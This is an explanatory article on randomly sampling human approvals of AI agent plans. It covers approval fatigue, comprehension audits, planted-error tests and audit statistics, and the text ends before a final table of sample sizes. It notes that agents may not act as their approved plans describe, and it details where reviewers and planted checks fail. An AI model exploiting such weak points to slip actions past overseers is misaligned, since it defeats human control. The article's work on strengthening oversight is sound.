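# Auditing a random sample of approvals to check that reviewers understand the AI plans they approve

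## Why approvals are checked, and what sampling changes

Auditing a random sample of approvals is a proposed way to check whether reviewers understand the AI work they approve. This work is done by agents, which are programs built on a language model that take a goal, write a plan for reaching it, and carry out the plan by editing files, running commands or calling other software. Many organisations let an agent act only after a person has accepted its plan. An approval is a person's recorded decision that an AI-written plan, or a finished piece of AI work, may go ahead. Rubber-stamping is approving without the understanding that an approval should show.

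For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads the project's files and writes a plan. In most set-ups it cannot edit the code until the user responds. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can accept the plan and let the agent work under an automatic safety check, accept it but approve each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. Pressing Shift+Tab also accepts the plan. A user who chooses the automatic option may not be asked anything else until the work is finished, so most of the protection a human can add has to come from reading the plan.

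### Approval without understanding

Suppose that 2 plans in every 100 would do serious harm, and that a reviewer stops a share c of the harmful ones. Then 2 × (1 − c) harmful plans per hundred go ahead. A reviewer who accepts whatever appears on the screen stops none of them, so c is zero and both go ahead, just as they would with no reviewer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Such approval can also do harm, because colleagues who see it may drop checks they would otherwise have made. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control although the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Even diligent reviewers may lack time, expertise,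 evidence or the authority to say no.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what an approver has to do at each decision: judge it as an expert in the task, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions. They doubt that current interfaces support such demanding work, and they describe "approval fatigue", in which people who answer repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. They also report that experienced developers take a shortcut by treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The agent may not act as planned. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. Even a reviewer who fully understands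 the plan can therefore miss errors in its execution.

Understanding a plan is also different from being right about it. A reviewer can follow every step of a proposed database change, judge the risk of locking out customers for an hour to be small, and turn out to be wrong. The approval was a mistake, but the reviewer understood the plan. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an invented case. An engineer saw a six-point swing on one benchmark, reran the test under different conditions and reported the second result. When auditors ask, the engineer names three possible causes, admits not knowing which was responsible, and explains the decision to move on. The reasoning is flawed, and the engineer cannot justify leaving out the first run, but the team still passes, with recommendations. Research always contains errors of judgment, and an audit that failed people for them would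 no longer isolate the loss of understanding and would give people more to hide.

Reviewers probably often rubber-stamp plans that then run without trouble, because most plans are fine. A clean record of outcomes is therefore weak evidence that reviewers understood the plans they approved.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding of a task that a person needs to oversee an AI system doing it. A person above the threshold can check more than whether an output sounds plausible, can rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and can recognise when the work has passed a limit and somebody else must decide. Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. The threshold is well below the ability to do the whole job by hand. A software developer need not remember syntax, but has to know which conditions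 the code must preserve, how it can fail and what its design is for. Lin and colleagues would test this understanding without AI help, because repeating the system's explanation does not show that a person can reason without it.

Their position paper reports no experiment and gives no number for any particular job. Their claim that oversight often collapses at the threshold, instead of weakening gradually, is a conjecture. A pass mark does not depend on that conjecture, since driving examiners set one for an ability that varies smoothly.

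### How people approve in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, in which Claude Code asks permission for a single action, such as running a command. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses these prompts.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so c, as defined above, was 0.136. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and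 about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is a small example of a planted error, a flaw that someone inserts to see whether the reviewer catches it. The command was so blatant that the result is hard to dismiss. But the testers were working on a stranger's project and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer on a live system might look more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session. The fall is consistent with fatigue, but the test did not track any one person getting tired. Anthropic was also explaining a product change, making the automatic checker the default in place of manual prompts, which lets its agents run longer without interruption. It still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure.

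Users rejected 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently engage more closely with a plan than with one more shell command in a long series, so the 13.6% figure should not be assumed to apply to plan review.

But the 39% rejection rate for plans does not measure understanding either. A user may press "No, keep planning", which counts as a rejection, because the plan is dangerous, because it uses the wrong library, or because the user has thought of another feature. None of these reasons shows how well users understood the 61% of plans they accepted. The 97% approval rate for commands does not show that reviewers are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. Kasneci and Kasneci note that reviewers may pass most outputs unchanged because the model is good or because the review is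 ceremonial, and that the count alone cannot distinguish the two. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what reviewers detect, the quality of their interventions, the time they take and how well the system recovers.

Data on open-source software are similarly ambiguous. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations active in AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. They looked at merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that a contributor proposed and the project accepted. Among those with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by at least one human other than the author stayed near 80% throughout. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower among those with detected AI use, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by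 their number of contributors.

Reviewers kept reviewing pull requests but commented less. For work without detected AI use, they left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024 and 1.82 in June 2026. For work with detected AI use, the June figure was 1.44. Much of the drop comes from larger pull requests rather than less attention from reviewers. The figures for work without detected AI use imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10, while the average reviewed pull request grew from around 370 lines to around 600.

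The decline does not show whether reviewers understood those longer changes. A careful reader may find nothing to object to, and the line counts include generated files that may need no comment. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention and accept that such measures cannot prove that reviewers understand the code or that their understanding has declined. The group without detected AI use probably also contains a good deal of AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace in the record.

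### A brief test for everyone, or a long one for a few

If counts of approvals, rejections and comments don't show whether reviewers understand the plans they approve, an organisation that wants to know has to test for understanding. It could ask reviewers a few questions before each plan goes ahead. This universal check covers every plan, including any that would do damage, but people learn to get through short questions. Lin and colleagues warn that prompts meant to make users think turn into a ritual in which users type generic answers with minimal effort, especially where the organisation rewards speed.

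An organisation could instead test every approval in depth. A deep audit is a thorough examination, usually oral and with follow-up questions, of whether a reviewer understood one approved plan. The follow-up questions make a memorised summary much less useful to the reviewer. But deep audits take a long time. The version that Bodkin and colleagues describe allows ninety minutes for the meeting, not counting the examiner's preparation. If a plan took ten minutes to review, the audit would take far longer than the review.

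The remaining option is to examine a few randomly chosen approvals thoroughly instead of checking every one. The share examined is the audit fraction, q. An organisation with 1,000 approvals a month and a q of 2% would audit 20 of them in depth and leave 980 unexamined.

Financial auditors work this way when they examine a sample of a company's transactions and draw a conclusion about all of them. Bodkin and colleagues also model their audit report partly on the financial auditor's opinion, which states a verdict from a fixed set of categories and the basis for it. Random selection justifies generalising from the sample to all approvals. If every approval has the same chance of selection, nobody can steer the sample towards the plans that people understood best. The organisation can then compare the result with its tolerable rate, the highest share it will accept of approvals given without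 understanding.

Unlike an invoice, a reviewer's understanding of a plan can change before the audit. The reviewer may study the plan after hearing about the audit, or may honestly have forgotten it, so the examiner has to establish what the reviewer understood on the day of the approval.

The published proposal is also broader in scale than a scheme that holds one reviewer to account for one plan. Bodkin and colleagues wrote for AI companies' research departments. Their proposed audits cover a "contribution", which may bundle hundreds of code changes, and require only that someone on the team can explain each important part.

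### Measuring and deterring

Auditing a random sample of approvals can measure how often reviewers fail to understand the plans they approve, and it can make reviewers more careful. People tend to conflate these two purposes, although they have different requirements.

Measuring means estimating the failure rate, f, which is the share of approvals that reviewers gave without adequate understanding, whether or not anyone finds out. This requires a random sample and good examiners. Audit sensitivity, s, is the chance that a deep audit fails a reviewer who did not understand the plan, and the false-failure rate, α, is the chance that it fails one who did. If s is low, reviewers who bluff fluently pass, and the problem looks smaller than it is. A less ambitious aim is to learn whether there is a problem at all, which depends on the detection probability, the chance that a sample contains at least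 one failed audit, given f. Neither aim requires reviewers to fear the audit, and fear may even distort the measurement by giving them a reason to cram.

Deterrence is the change in reviewers' behaviour that comes from knowing they might be audited. It works only if reviewers know about the random audits, think their chance of being audited is high enough to matter, and care about the result. It does not require an accurate estimate, so audits might deter rubber-stamping even when there are too few of them to give a usable figure for f. An organisation might also measure f well without changing anyone's habits.

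Bodkin and colleagues describe detection as the main purpose of the audits and the incentive for reviewers as a secondary benefit. They expect this benefit because, in a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking. They do not want individuals disciplined for failed audits. A failure pauses the release of whatever depends on the work, which puts the pressure on teams and managers. Without individual discipline, reviewers have less reason to hide what they do not know, so the audit results are more accurate, but a reviewer with forty plans in the queue may also have less reason to check each one carefully.

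Once reviewers know about the audits, the sample measures f under auditing, and f may change if the audits stop. If reviewers can guess which approvals the auditors will draw, they can be careful only with those, and the sample will make the other approvals look better than they are.

A failed audit can halt a plan that has not yet run. With q at 2%, audits reach about one in fifty rubber-stamped approvals. For the other forty-nine, sampling helps only if it has already made the reviewer read more carefully or led the organisation to change how it reviews.

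## What happens in one deep audit

Bodkin and colleagues call their version of a deep audit a comprehension audit and compare it to a thesis defence or a design review. The auditors examine the people who directed a piece of research and accepted the result, however much of the work AI agents did. The auditors examine these people as a group.

### From preparation to verdict

The auditors begin without telling the team. They read the specifications, code, experimental results and history of changes, and look for records of what the team understood at the time. They may use AI to find information and learn the material, but they must know the work well enough to run the meeting themselves. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors who are experts in the subject and have had the kind of introduction a new technical employee gets. Anyone who contributed meaningfully to the work or supervised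 it cannot audit it.

From this reading the auditors write an agenda of topics and possible follow-up questions. If they decide a meeting is unnecessary, because the records already show understanding or the risk is low, they may file a screening report instead. Nobody can fail on a screening report. Work selected at random must always go to a meeting, because otherwise the auditors could drop the cases whose records looked good, and the remaining sample would make the organisation look worse than it is.

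The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting. Its managers propose who attends. The auditors compare the names with the record of who did the work, and can call in others or disregard someone who had no part in it. The meeting must happen before the team has time to learn what it didn't know, though Bodkin and colleagues give no number of days. If the team misses the deadline, the result is "Unable to Assess" and its work goes on hold until the meeting takes place. A team can still postpone deliberately and use the delay to study.

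In the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. The people answering may use software, including an AI assistant, to find a file and put it on the screen, but not to analyse anything or produce an answer. They must answer on the spot and say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors repeat back what they have heard so that the speaker can correct them, then ask further questions. They can leave the agenda whenever an answer sounds rehearsed.

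Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of understanding. They expect a thorough grasp of the design, how the software behaves and the process the team followed. They expect good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results, and appropriate care with both. They do not expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does internally, beyond what the industry as a whole understands.

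The auditors grade each area, and then the work as a whole, as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions. One critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers about an important part, results in a failure. The work gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing the gaps, if they are in less important parts or exist because a colleague who had the knowledge has left.

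The attendees see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If they still disagree, they or their managers can appeal to an audit review board, which relies mainly on the original meeting because a second one would give the team more time to study. After a failure, the organisation must stop releasing any system that depends on the work, even for internal testing, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have verified the fix. This applies during an appeal too. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The auditors monitor these measures, but the organisation's own research and engineering leaders enforce them, and they are often the people who want the release.

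### Two invented cases

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable drafted and they edited. The examples show how they want auditors to apply the rules, but are not evidence that real auditors would do so.

In the first case, a five-person team has built a test harness, a program that trains many variants of a model and compares them. The harness runs each variant in isolation and calculates a single score from its accuracy, its safety score and the share of regression tests it passes (these check that nothing has stopped working). It then sends the best variant to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program over six weeks.

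The team lead describes all this fluently. An auditor asks why the team used one combined score instead of a separate pass mark for each test. The lead answers that separate marks had stalled too many runs, and that the team had tuned the weights on six earlier batches. The auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead replies that the harness would leave it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the harness ranks incomplete runs too, and fills in each missing result with the median of the completed runs. Nobody present knows whether an incomplete run has ever won.

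For example, suppose the three results count equally, the median completed run scores 0.90 on the regression tests and 0.80 on safety, and the best completed run averages 0.85. A run that scores 0.90 on accuracy and then crashes gets those median scores for the two tests it never took. Its average is 0.87, so the harness sends it on to the other teams, even if it would have scored 0.30 on safety.

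The team passes on design but fails on software behaviour, so it fails overall. It has to find out whether an incomplete run was ever promoted, correct the scoring, and show the auditors that it now understands the scoring. Until then, the harness may not promote anything.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that auditors need to follow up answers instead of using a fixed questionnaire. But a questionnaire could have included the question about early stops, and a marker who had read the code would have spotted the wrong answer. The follow-up added a check of a confident answer against the program itself, in front of the people responsible. Bodkin and colleagues also stress that every process measure looked good while the gap grew: the automatic tests passed, and somebody had reviewed every change. That doesn't quite fit their own account, in which the auditors chose this team because its output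 had tripled while review comments per line fell.

By contrast, the team whose engineer had the six-point swing on one benchmark passed despite a flawed analysis. The engineer had logged the swing as unresolved and could say which part of the benchmark the most likely bug would affect. Finding the cause would have taken about two days, but the release needed the report that week, and the team lead had agreed to put that off. The auditors still found two faults: a second run with a different random seed on a different machine does not show that the first result was wrong, and nobody had entered the problem in the bug tracker.

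Both the lead and the engineer said "I don't know". The engineer had known about the gap before the audit and could reason about it, whereas the lead held a false belief about what the program did. But the engineer had also claimed that the reported numbers did not depend on the cause, which the rerun could not establish. A stricter auditor might call that a failure to understand the analysis. The team probably benefits from the lower standard for analysis of results, which requires only familiarity. A mistake of the same size about how the software behaves might well have caused the team to fail the audit.

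### One reviewer and one plan

A team passes if, for each question, somebody in the room can answer it. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of knowing an answer, the chance that at least one of them knows it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A reviewer examined alone has a 60% chance. An organisation that applied the team standard to single reviewers would therefore fail them far more often than teams, even if each knew as much as a team member. It needs to ask single reviewers only about what they had to know to approve the plan.

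The examiner also has less to ask about, because a plan that has not run has no results. The examiner can ask only what the plan would do, why it should work and what the reviewer checked before accepting it. For a plan to move a customer database to a new server, the examiner might ask which step nobody can undo, what customers would see if the copying stopped halfway, and what would have made the reviewer reject the plan. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests similar questions to measure whether a reviewer can interpret an AI system. They test whether the reviewer can predict how the output would change with different inputs, pick out the inputs that mattered most, and tell when the output might be wrong. The examiner can apply these questions to a plan by asking, for example,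 what would change if the database were ten times larger.

An audit of a plan has to come with much less notice than an audit of code. Nobody can master six weeks of code overnight, but a reviewer with a free evening could study a two-page plan properly for the first time. The examiner would therefore have to call within an hour or so of the approval. If the examiner waited a few weeks, the reviewer would have time to forget the plan.

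The examiner also has fewer records to work from than someone auditing a research team, which leaves behind code changes, experiment logs and notes of its decisions. A reviewer who pressed a key to accept a plan leaves only a record of the time and perhaps a comment. The examiner should at least work from the exact version of the plan the reviewer saw, since the agent may have revised it later.

A team audit can reveal a gap in understanding without singling out any one member, but when a reviewer works alone, any gap is attributed to that person, even where the organisation keeps the rule against punishing individuals.

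### How examiners go wrong

An examiner lowers the audit sensitivity, s, by passing reviewers who did not understand their plans when they approved them, and raises the false-failure rate, α, by failing reviewers who did. A perfect examiner would have s = 1 and α = 0. The organisation has to decide beforehand whether a conditional pass counts as a failure, because doing so can raise s and α but never lower them.

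Suppose that s is 0.8 and α is 0.05, and that reviewers did not understand 10% of the plans they approved. In 200 audits, the examiner would fail 16 of the 20 reviewers who did not understand the plan and 9 of the 180 who did, so 9 of the 25 failures would be undeserved. If reviewers had failed to understand only 2% of plans, the same examiner would fail about 3 reviewers who did not understand the plan and 10 who did. A single failed audit is therefore weaker evidence when an organisation's reviewers are better, and such an organisation has a greater need for a working appeals process.

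Examiner skill affects both rates. An examiner who had not studied the harness would have accepted the lead's answer about early stops, and one who had misread the code might have rejected a correct answer.

The choice of questions matters as much. Suppose a plan has 12 important parts, the reviewer misunderstood one, and the examiner has time to ask about 4, picked at random. The examiner has a one in three chance of picking the misunderstood part, so s cannot exceed about 33% for a reviewer like this, however searching the questions are. A reviewer who barely read the plan will have misunderstood many parts and is easier to catch. The examiner can improve the odds by starting with the parts that could do the most damage. Asking more questions also helps, but it raises α when one bad answer is enough to fail. If a reviewer who understands the plan has a 1% chance of badly fumbling any one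 answer, the chance of at least one bad fumble in ten questions is 9.6%.

Nervous people give worse answers. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to make allowance for anxiety, disability and language, to give people time, and to judge understanding instead of fluency or confidence. These allowances should lower α, but they probably also lower s a little, because auditors will sometimes mistake ignorance for nerves.

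The hardest part is separating what the reviewer knew at the time of approval from what they have learned since. Later study lowers s, and forgetting raises α. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected questions, old records and a duty to disclose later learning. That duty puts honest reviewers at a disadvantage, because a reviewer who admits to reading up on a step the night before loses credit for an answer that might have earned credit if they had kept quiet. The auditors may also count missing documentation as evidence of poor understanding, which penalizes reviewers who think carefully but write little down.

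Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot at a leading AI company to measure how consistently auditors grade. Two auditors would grade each audit separately before discussing it. The target is at least 90% agreement on the ratings for each area, and at least 90% agreement on whether an area contains any minor gap. In October 2026 the pilot was still a proposal.

Two auditors can agree 90% of the time without recognising the same failures, if failures are rare. For example, if each fails a random 5% of areas and passes the rest, they will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The target for minor gaps is harder to reach by chance, because such gaps should be more common. Two auditors who each reported a gap in a random 30% of areas would agree only 58% of the time.

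Even real agreement would leave s unknown, since two auditors who both believe a fluent bluffer agree perfectly. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if the pilot found no gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit did not work. Staged audits might help. Some volunteers would study a plan properly and others would read only its summary and bluff, without the examiner knowing which. The share of bluffers who failed would estimate s, and the share of careful readers who failed would estimate α. But the bluffers would know they were bluffing, whereas the lead in the test-harness case sincerely believed the wrong answer, and examiners may find sincere mistakes easier or harder to expose.

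### Planted errors

An organisation can avoid most of these judgements by planting an error in a plan, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command in its Claude Code study. The reviewer cannot prepare for the test after approving the plan, and nobody has to judge the quality of an explanation.

But catching a flaw is different from understanding a plan. A reviewer who knows nothing about moving databases may still notice a step that deletes the backups, and one who understands the whole move may miss that step at the end of a long day. Planting errors therefore lets an organisation estimate the share of harmful plans that reviewers stop, provided the harm resembles what it planted. In a deep audit, the examiner looks for knowledge that should also help reviewers with flaws nobody thought to plant.

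*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio that can show whether planted flaws resemble real ones. It divides the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that somebody else planted. If reviewers miss 50% of the agent's real mistakes and 20% of planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and the planted errors make the reviewers look better than they are. Ghanem is mainly concerned with AI systems that check one another and share blind spots, but the ratio also applies to a person who reads the machine's opinion before forming one. The miss rate for real mistakes is hard to measure, because the organisation needs a collection of real mistakes found by other means.

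Airports have long used planted errors to test the people who screen luggage. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how a screener who misses a projected item also gets a message. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that American airport security used such images alongside covert tests. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the standard set of images that the government approves.

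Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to bring real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected images also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of images found was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a real skill. But screeners found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so the scores overstate how well they find real items. Some of the images may look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the projected images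 were unrealistic.

Scoring one person fairly takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per luggage screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Where a score has consequences for the individual, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A reviewer who sees 40 plans a week, 3% of them with planted errors, would see 1.2 planted errors a week and take about 83 weeks to reach 100. The luggage figures won't apply exactly to plans, but they suggest using planted errors to assess a department or a review screen before using them to rank individuals.

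Regular planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, which is partly why airports project fake threats onto X-ray images of bags. Reviewers have the same problem when nearly all the plans they see are sound.

A planted step is riskier than a projected image of a gun because an agent could carry it out, so the organisation has to make sure that accepting the altered plan starts nothing. The agent should hold only the clean plan, and the button that accepts the altered plan should only display a message. The reviewer should learn immediately that the flaw was a test and then review the clean plan from the beginning, as an airport screener rechecks a bag after a projected image. Somebody other than the reviewer needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that no colleague copies one into real work.

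Reviewers may also mistake a real flaw for a test, so the organisation has to investigate every reported flaw that is not on the list. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger in which a screener wrongly assumes that a bag is safe because the system has reported that it contains no projected item. The airport's screeners knew about the monitoring. An organisation should tell its reviewers too, because they would probably trust the organisation less if they found out by accident.

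Planted errors also become less useful as a test over time. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, yet the average share of images that screeners found rose until the scores no longer distinguished good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

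### Official guidance on testing reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss how to check this. An inspector could use a checklist, asking whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation can pass even if its overseers fail to catch bad outputs. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Such studies cost far more, and the results may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using them where a checklist gives an unclear result. They also warn that organisations can justify almost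 any form of oversight in hindsight. An examiner faces the same problem when a reviewer explains an approval after the event.

The ICO's audit guidance *Human review* lists a form of planted error, "mystery shopping", as an option for ensuring that reviewers' input is meaningful. The organisation supplies deliberately misleading information, but the guidance does not explain how to do this safely. The ICO's firmer expectations include manageable caseloads, adequate training and a log of when and why reviewers overrode the AI.

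UK law places special conditions on solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing a loan. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns that decisions approved by human reviewers may still count as solely automated if the reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Most plans by coding agents fall outside these rules, but the ICO's reasoning is relevant to them. A deep audit would give reviewers a chance to show that they genuinely assessed the plan.

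The ICO published a draft update for consultation in March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the draft counts human involvement as meaningful only if a person assesses every decision while it can still be changed. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. An organisation could still audit a sample of approvals as long as a person reviews every decision, but it could not use 20 good audits as a reason to stop reviewing the other 980.

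## How many audits are enough

The number of audits an organisation needs depends on whether it wants to detect a problem, measure its size or confirm that each reviewer understands the plans they approve. For example, if reviewers did not understand 10% of the 1,000 plans they approved in a month, a random sample of 20 would include none of those plans about 12% of the time, and every audited reviewer would pass.

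### The chance of finding a failure

It is easiest to start with a perfect examiner, who fails every reviewer who did not understand the plan and nobody else. If the failure rate is f, a randomly drawn approval passes its audit with probability 1 − f. Two independent draws both pass with probability (1 − f)², and n draws all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Otherwise at least one audit fails, so the detection probability is

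P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 10%, one audit has a 10% chance of finding a failure, ten audits have a 65% chance and 22 have a 90% chance. Each extra audit adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones passed. Rearranging the formula gives the number of audits for any chosen detection probability:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

For a 90% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate, this is 2.303 ÷ 0.0513 = 44.9, or 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the results for three failure rates:

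| Failure rate | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Their main concern is a systematic loss of understanding across a research department. If reviewers didn't adequately understand 25% of the plans they approved, 17 audits per quarter would almost certainly find at least one such approval. If the rate were 5%, the same 17 audits would have only a 58% chance of finding one. At 1%, an organisation would need 230 audits for a 90% chance.

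Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 10%. If the rate were 2%, the chance with 22 audits would be 36%. If the pilot found one failure in 22 audits, the organisation still would not know whether failures were rare or widespread, because the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.1% to 23%.

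### What a clean sample supports

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every audit in the sample passes. The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

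*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can put an upper bound of about 3% on its rate. The paper gives the rule for samples above 30. For 20 clean audits, the rule gives a bound of 15%, while the exact figure is 13.9%.

Suppose an organisation has 20 reviewers who each approve 100 plans a quarter, 2,000 in all. It sets a tolerable rate of 5%, so it would accept up to 100 approvals a quarter given without adequate understanding. At that rate, the chance that every audit passes is 5.1% with 58 audits and 4.8% with 59. The organisation therefore needs 59 clean audits, just under 3% of approvals, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%.

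The total number of approvals, 2,000 here, barely affects how many audits are needed. The formula assumes that the chance of drawing a bad approval stays constant, but auditors never draw the same approval twice, so each one that passes slightly raises the share of bad approvals among the rest. An exact calculation gives 58 audits instead of 59 for 2,000 approvals, and 59 for 20,000. Appendix 2 of IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard on audit sampling, describes the effect of population size as negligible for large populations.

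The audit fraction is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Auditing 3% of 2,000 approvals means 60 audits, but auditing 3% of 200 means six, and six clean audits leave an upper bound of about 39% on the failure rate. A small organisation could pool a year's audits, but the bound would apply to the year's average, and the rate in one quarter might be higher.

The 95% is the chance that an organisation with a failure rate of 5% would find at least one failure in 59 audits. It is not the probability that f is below 5%, which also depends on what the organisation knew before the audits. For example, earlier audits might have convinced a manager that there was a 90% chance that f was 6%, and a 10% chance that new training had cut it to 1%. A clean sample of 59 would occur 2.6% of the time if f were 6% and 55% of the time if it were 1%. Weighting these figures by the manager's initial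 beliefs leaves a 30% chance that f is 6%, above the tolerable rate.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such earlier knowledge openly, and warns that a cautious upper bound can cause mistakes when people base later decisions on it. Suppose one team has 20 clean audits and another has 59. Their upper bounds are 13.9% and 5.0%, so a manager who ranked the teams by these bounds would rate the first team worse only because it had fewer audits. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes a similar problem in drug safety, where the rule of three can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more common than it is.

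### How financial auditors choose a sample

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic to check whether a company's staff follow a rule, such as having an authorised person approve each invoice. They call this attribute sampling, because they record only whether each item has a given attribute, and they call a breach of the rule a deviation. The organisation with 59 audits is using a special case called discovery sampling, in which the auditor expects no deviations and draws just enough items to have a good chance of finding one if the deviation rate is unacceptable.

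The tolerable rate also comes from financial auditing. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of American public companies. Under this standard, auditors choose the highest deviation rate they would accept without relying less on the rule they are testing. It suggests 5% or less when they want a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when they also have other tests. In its example, finding no deviations in 60 items gives acceptable support for a 5% limit.

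GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers audits of US federal agencies, gives a minimum sample of 58 for the same limit at 95% confidence. The formula gives 94.9% for 58 items, so the difference from 59 is due to rounding. For routine tests of controls, the manual uses 90% confidence and a sample of 45, because the auditor usually has other evidence from interviews, observation and checks on the accounts. An organisation that audits approvals has much less other evidence, since approval rates and comment counts do not measure understanding, so it has reason to prefer 95%.

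The comparison with financial auditing is limited because a reviewer's understanding usually leaves very little documentary evidence. PCAOB says that sampling generally does not suit controls that leave none. One of GAO's examples of a deviation is an "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual", but an initialled invoice passes this test even if the person who signed it never read it. In a deep audit, the examiner has to produce the evidence by asking questions. The arithmetic of the sample still holds, but the result depends much more on the examiner.

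### One or two failures

If one of the 59 audits fails, the failure rate in the sample is 1.7%, but the upper bound on f rises from just under 5% to 7.8%. If two fail, the bound rises to 10.3%. In both cases the best estimate of f is still below the tolerable rate, but the organisation can no longer claim with 95% confidence that f is below that rate. The PCAOB likewise treats two or more deviations in 60 items as a sign that the risk of the true deviation rate exceeding 5% may be unacceptably high.

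A rule that requires a clean sample is hard on good organisations. One with a failure rate of 1%, well inside the tolerable rate, would get through 59 audits without a failure only 55% of the time. It can improve its chances by planning a larger sample from the start and allowing a few failures. For a tolerable rate of 5%, the sample sizes are:

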